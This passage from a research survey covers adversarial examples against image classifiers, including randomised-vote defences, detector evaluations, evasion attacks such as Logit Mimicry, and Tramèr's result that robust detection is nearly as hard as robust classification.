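| Definition of success | 100 copies per vote | 1,000 copies per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label in 99% of votes | 61% | 54% |
| Wrong label in half of the votes | 50% | 50% |
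| An even chance of at least one wrong label in ten votes | 43% | 48% |

Each share generally requires a different depth past the boundary, and so a different distortion. Anyone who publishes a robustness-perturbation curve for a random vote therefore needs to report the number of copies, the number of attempts and the required flip rate. *Dynamic Defense Approach for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) partly does this. It plots success against distortion for a randomised ensemble, estimates the probability of success from repeated predictions, and uses an abstention threshold to limit the risk of a wrong label.

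*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated attempts at an attack. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability p each time, the chance that it does so N times in a row is pᴺ. A classifier that reuses the same noise for every prediction gives the same image the same label each time, so resubmitting it gains the attacker nothing.

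Lucas and colleagues compared randomised smoothing with a fixed-noise version on CIFAR-10, using 100,000 noisy copies of each test image grouped into votes of different sizes. Under repeated attempts, randomised smoothing was less accurate than the fixed-noise version, even with 100 copies per vote. Fixing the noise did not make the classifier easier to attack with PGD, as long as each vote used at least about five copies. They conclude that the robustness comes from combining predictions around the image rather than from the unpredictability of those predictions.

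Chance errors can also mislead the evaluator. Suppose a vote mislabels a clean image once in 1,000 predictions. A solver that checks the label at 1,000 steps then has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label. If this happens early, a benchmark that keeps the smallest perturbation counted as a success will record a distortion close to zero.

For this reason, *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) keeps the set of noise vectors fixed during a series of attacks on one image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends first checking that an attack succeeds with the randomness fixed, then gradually reintroducing the randomness. The attack should average over many random draws, as expectation over transformation does. The final test should use new noise, as in He and colleagues' tests of OptMargin.

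Neither AttackBench nor Scionis and colleagues' benchmark includes a classifier that votes at random. AttackBench has one network with a certified defence, but its certificate does not come from a vote. Scionis and colleagues warn that their gradient-based solvers cannot faithfully evaluate defences with non-differentiable parts, and a count of labels is non-differentiable.

Adding a vote to either benchmark would also require a new computing budget. If each step of an attack runs 100 noisy copies of an image forwards and backwards through the network, that step uses 200 passes. AttackBench's limit would then allow ten steps, and the largest ensemble of Scionis and colleagues would be limited to 60 steps across all its attacks.

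## Whether low distortion makes an adversarial example hard to detect

Cao and Gong assumed that any adversarial example distorted enough to fool the majority vote would be easy to detect. Detection can mean that a person notices the change, that a statistical test flags the image, or that the decision boundaries around the image look unusual. Low distortion makes the change harder for people to notice, but its effect on statistical tests is mixed. A detector that examined the surrounding decision boundaries made more mistakes on heavily distorted examples than on lightly distorted ones.

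### What people notice

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, used distances between MNIST digits to illustrate how norms can differ from perception. He left out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In his example, a digit of another class was closer to the original than a noisy copy of the original was, under each of L0, L1 and L2. Uniform noise is an unfavourable case for these norms, and he notes that L0 and L1 can do better on other examples.

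In the same comparison, the two digits of different classes that were closest in L1 were only 3.21 apart in L2. OptMargin's average perturbation on MNIST is larger, at 4.42, yet He and colleagues found the original digit still distinctly visible. The L2 norm does not depend on whether the changed pixels form a stroke that turns one digit into another or a haze that a reader can ignore. A change with a large norm also need not be conspicuous, as the Shadow Attack's smooth shifts in brightness show.

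Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, give a rough idea of when changes become visible. On MNIST, they judged an average L2 distortion of 3.68 close to perceptible and 3.81 just noticeable. On CIFAR-10, they found 1.1 entirely imperceptible. OptMargin's perturbations exceed both figures on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they average 0.246, less than a quarter of 1.1.

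The researchers made these judgements about their own pictures. A controlled study would show viewers altered and unaltered images in random order and count how often they identified them correctly. The result would probably depend on whether viewers also saw the original. In an MNIST image, grey specks on the black background look wrong even without the original for comparison, whereas slight noise is normal in a small colour photograph.

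### Ten statistical tests

A test can find patterns that people miss, so an invisible perturbation may still be detectable. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers, using their own targeted L2 attack. They first assumed an attacker who did not know about the detector, then one with full knowledge of it.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against attacks that were not designed to evade them. One reason is that the designers had often tested on FGSM and JSMA, which produce larger perturbations. A detector that uses the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of the examples from those attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which distorts images less, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images.

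Blurring had the opposite effect. This defence replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood before classification, and it undid 80% of the Carlini-Wagner examples that lay just past the boundary. An attacker who did not plan for the blur had to triple the distortion for the examples to survive it. Like the vote, blurring works because minimal-distortion examples are fragile.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector has to fool it and the classifier together. Several detectors are neural networks whose output Z_D is positive for images they consider adversarial. Carlini and Wagner combined such a detector with the classifier by adding an extra class, "adversarial", with the logit

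(Z_D + 1) × (the classifier's largest logit).

If the largest logit is positive, the combined network picks the extra class when Z_D is above zero and an original class when it is below. The attacker can then run the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack on this network, aiming for one of the original classes. The table shows how much distortion was needed by attacks designed for each detector.

| Detector | Dataset | Mean L2, no detector | Mean L2, evading it |
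|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial images | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Blur | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Kernel density estimation compares the network's last hidden layer output for an image with the outputs for training images that have the same label. If few of those outputs are close, the detector flags the image. Evading it on MNIST took 86% more distortion. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the adversarial examples looked more typical of their wrong class than the original images did of their true class.

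The dropout detector resembles the majority vote most closely. It runs the image through 30 random versions of the network and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first added this variance to the combined network described above, but the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then chose a fixed sample of versions and attacked all of them together, as OptMargin later did with displaced copies. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10.

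Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken. An example that fools many random versions of one network needs about as much distortion as one that fools a separately trained network. On MNIST, examples made for one dropout network fooled a second one 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the average distortion rose to 4.23.

The remaining detectors show how easily a test can rely on a quirk of the dataset. One checked for unusual values in the last principal components, the directions in which natural images vary least. It worked on MNIST because border pixels are almost always black in natural digits and slightly grey in adversarial ones. Natural and adversarial CIFAR-10 images showed no such difference. Even on MNIST, an attacker can avoid the test by changing only the earlier components. Another test, which compares whole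 sets of images, could not distinguish 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from natural ones.

An attacker who must evade a detector as well as fool the classifier generally needs a larger perturbation. On MNIST, the increase makes the changes visible, but on CIFAR-10 even a fivefold increase left the images looking unaltered.

### Decision boundaries around the image

He and colleagues built a detector from the boundary distances and purity scores they had measured around clean and adversarial images. The detector is a small neural network that passes an image's distances, sorted from shortest to longest, through two convolutional layers. It then combines the output with the purity scores for the one, two and three most common neighbouring classes, and classifies the image as natural or adversarial.

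They trained and tested a separate detector for each type of attack. The table gives the results on normally trained classifiers. "False alarms" are natural images that the detector flagged, and "missed" are adversarial examples that it accepted. RMS distortion is in levels out of 255 on all three datasets so that the values can be compared.

| Dataset and attack | RMS distortion | False alarms | Missed |
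|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, OptBrittle | 19 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| MNIST, OptMargin | 40 | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, FGSM | 56 | 7.0% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-10, OptBrittle | 0.82 | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| CIFAR-10, OptMargin | 1.13 | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 8.00 | 20.0% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, OptBrittle | 0.13 | 1% | 0% |
| ImageNet, OptMargin | 0.26 | 4% | 3% |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 7.9 | 39% | 41% |

On every dataset, the average of the two error rates rises with distortion, but it would have to fall for Cao and Gong's argument to hold. On ImageNet, FGSM examples have about 30 times the distortion of OptMargin examples, yet the detector is not much better than chance at recognising the FGSM examples.

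The likely reason is that the detector responds to how far an image lies past the boundary, and a larger perturbation often moves it further. FGSM takes one large step regardless of where the boundary is, so its successful examples often end up well inside the wrong region. On ImageNet, these examples were also closer to natural images in their neighbouring classes and their resistance to noise.

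The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distortion, because the attacks differ in other ways too and FGSM produced fewer successful examples for training. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet detectors also had little training data, at most 350 images each. A test that varied the length of one kind of perturbation would measure the effect of distortion more directly.

The detector's accuracy also depends on which attack it was trained on. On the normally trained MNIST network, a detector trained on OptBrittle examples missed 74.1% of OptMargin examples. The figure was 39.8% on the adversarially trained MNIST network and above 50% on both CIFAR-10 networks. Training on OptMargin examples worked for both attacks, and the resulting MNIST detector missed only 0.6% of OptBrittle examples. A defender should therefore train the detector on the examples that are harder to detect.

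He and colleagues report 90.4% worst-case accuracy on MNIST, where the worst case is that every incoming image is of the type the detector gets wrong more often. For the detector trained on OptMargin, that type is natural images, 9.6% of which it flags as adversarial. By the same rule, accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 96.4% with the adversarially trained network. That figure is less certain because its error rates are consistent with a test on only 83 pairs of images, in which case the 3.6% of false alarms would be three images.

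Even the MNIST detector would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If ten of every 10,000 images were OptMargin examples, it would catch about nine of them and raise about 959 false alarms. Detection is also slow. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, measuring the boundary in 1,000 directions took about 70 seconds per natural image. He and colleagues did not attack the detector and left open whether an attacker could imitate the boundaries around natural images.

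### Tests that add noise

Adding noise to an image takes less computation and also shows how the classifier treats nearby images. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, observed that noise shifts the logits of an adversarial example towards its true class, even when the shift is too small to change the predicted label. For most natural images, noise does not shift the logits towards any particular class.

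Their test works as follows:

1. Let y be the label the network gives the image. For each other class z, compute Z_z − Z_y, which is negative because y has the largest logit.
2. Add random noise many times and compute the average change in this difference.
3. Subtract the average change for natural images with the same pair of classes, and divide by the standard deviation.
4. If the result exceeds a preset threshold for any z, flag the image. The class that exceeds its threshold by the most is the estimate of the true label.

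This test can work even when the noisy copies stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, whereas the vote needs them to cross back. On one of their CIFAR-10 networks, Roth and colleagues added noise to PGD examples that changed each value by at most 8 levels. The average probability of the true class rose but never became the highest, so noise alone would not generally have recovered the label. The test still caught 95.0% of the examples on that network, with 0.8% false alarms, and 99.1% on a larger one.

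These adversarial examples were farther from the nearest boundary than natural images were, with an average L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. The PGD attack used its full budget and so went well past the boundary, and the test detected an irregularity other than closeness to the boundary.

Roth and colleagues also tried an attack in which the attacker knows about the test and minimises the average loss over 100 noisy copies. This strategy, which is close to OptMargin's, reduced detection on the larger network from 99.1% to 71.4%, with 4.5% false alarms. They took the still-high detection rate as evidence that the test withstands such attackers.

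Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, found a better attack within months. Making an adversarial example robust to noise can give it logits that no natural image has, and a detector can look for those. To avoid this, their Logit Mimicry Attack computes the average logits of natural images in the target class, with and without noise, then searches for a perturbation that gives the altered image similar logits in both conditions.

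They compared three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. Each attack could change a value by at most 8 levels, and each succeeded against the classifier at least 99% of the time. The table shows how many examples each detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, for one of the four noise levels they tried. The trained detector is their own small neural network, which receives the same clean and noisy logits as Roth and colleagues' test.

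| Attack | Roth and colleagues' test | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, including noisy copies | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit Mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

With these thresholds, both detectors flagged natural images more than twice as often as they flagged mimicry examples. The attacker achieved this by changing only the objective, without a larger distortion limit.

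Hosseini and colleagues then retrained their detector on mimicry examples, which raised its detection rate to 62.7%. An attack on the new detector brought the rate back down to 1.7%. After many rounds of alternating attacks and training, the rate was 2.9%. They conclude that logit statistics cannot reveal adversarial examples. Every detector they tried failed, but this is a broad claim to base on one network and one dataset.

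*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a detector with two tests that are meant to be hard for an adversarial image to pass together. Natural images are robust to random noise, but an attack that follows the gradient can change their label in a few steps. The detector therefore flags an image if noise changes the network's output too much, or if a gradient attack needs too many steps to change the label. An OptBrittle example would tend to fail the noise test. An example pushed deep into the wrong region passes the noise test but fails the gradient test, because it is too far from the boundary.

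Yu and colleagues attacked their own detector with a loss that had a term for each requirement, allowing L∞ changes of up to 0.1, or about 25 levels. For targeted PGD examples on ImageNet, increasing the size of the optimisation steps cut the noise test's detection rate from 58.5% to 6.6%, but raised the rate for the test of nearness to the target class's boundary from 20.5% to 72.4%. The full detector caught at least 49% of the examples from each of the six targeted attacks in the main comparison.

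This result came with a 20% false alarm rate. With false alarms at 10%, the worst-case detection rate fell to 26.4%. On CIFAR-10, the worst-case rate was 37.4% with 20% false alarms, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector on that dataset because its natural images are less robust to noise and lie farther from the boundary. Checking a natural image took about five seconds. Like Roth and colleagues' 71.4%, all these detection rates also depend on the strength of the designers' own attack.

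Yu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the classifier but not the detector, and so were not trying to evade it. These attackers' examples were still harder to detect when the distortion limit was higher. On ImageNet, at a 5% false-alarm rate, raising the limit from 0.03 to 0.1 reduced the detection rate from 98.1% to 57.0% for Carlini-Wagner examples and from 97.6% to 89.6% for PGD examples.

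Roth and colleagues found the opposite, that detection rates rose as the attack became stronger. Both results may hold if detection rates first rise with distortion and then fall. Roth and colleagues included attacks so weak that they often failed to change the label, and a test has little to detect in an image that has barely changed. Both of Yu and colleagues' limits were large for ImageNet, where Roth and colleagues needed only 2 levels to fool the network on almost every image. Once an attack succeeds reliably, extra distortion lets it push the image farther from the decision boundary, which makes the adversarial example more robust to noise. Nobody has tested this explanation on a single detector across the whole range of distortion.

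In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences from leading conferences, although their designers had already tried adaptive attacks on them. No single strategy worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) repeats a related criticism of Roth and colleagues' test, which is that a test built for certain adversarial examples may not work for others.

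### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that rejecting a suspicious image can be only a limited amount easier than finding its true label if the defence must withstand every attack up to a given distance.

Consider a detector that either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε around a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never rejects anything:

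1. Run the detector on the submitted image x′. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and return that image's label.

Suppose x′ lies within ε/2 of x. The search in step 2 must then find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is in range and is accepted. Any image the search finds is within ε/2 of x′ and so within ε of x. Every image that the detector accepts within ε of x gets the true label, so the new classifier is correct. A detector that is robust at distance ε therefore yields a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2.

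The proof holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including the L2 and L∞ norms. Error-correcting codes use the same idea: a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. For a neural network, the search in step 2 is far too slow to carry out. Tramèr argues that the result is still informative because nobody knows how to use unlimited computation to make a classifier more robust, and the limiting factor seems to be training data. If someone found a way, the comparison with existing classifiers would be much weaker.

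Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier better than any known at the time. One detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier he knew of reached 30% at that distance. Another detector was said to detect attacks on MNIST up to an L2 distance of 8.9, although the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class is much smaller.

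The two noise-based detectors are among the least suspicious by this measure. Roth and colleagues' results imply 66% robust accuracy at 4 levels per value, below the 79% of the best classifier. Yu and colleagues' results imply only 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, because their detector misses half of the attacks and rejects a fifth of natural images. But the mimicry attack had defeated Roth and colleagues' test, so a claim that is plausible under the theorem can still be false.

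Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at distance ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at distance ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier gives a different label to any other image within ε/2 of it, so it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust. Certified defences fit this relationship closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in his comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4 levels per value, and a separately designed certified detector had 37% at 8 levels.

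Randomised smoothing can provide such a detector without an impossible search, because its certificate already covers every image within a given distance. Suppose the defender accepts a label only if its certified radius is at least 0.25. In 2019, Salman and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network for that radius gave 81% of test images a correct label that met this threshold. Apart from sampling error, an attacker must move one of these images by at least 0.5 for it to pass with a wrong label, which is about twice OptMargin's average distortion against the 2017 vote.

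For those images, no low-distortion attack can go undetected, even if people can't see the change. But the defender would reject or mislabel the other 19% of clean images, and the guarantee covers only perturbations up to 0.5, so it doesn't rule out the Shadow Attack, which uses larger ones.
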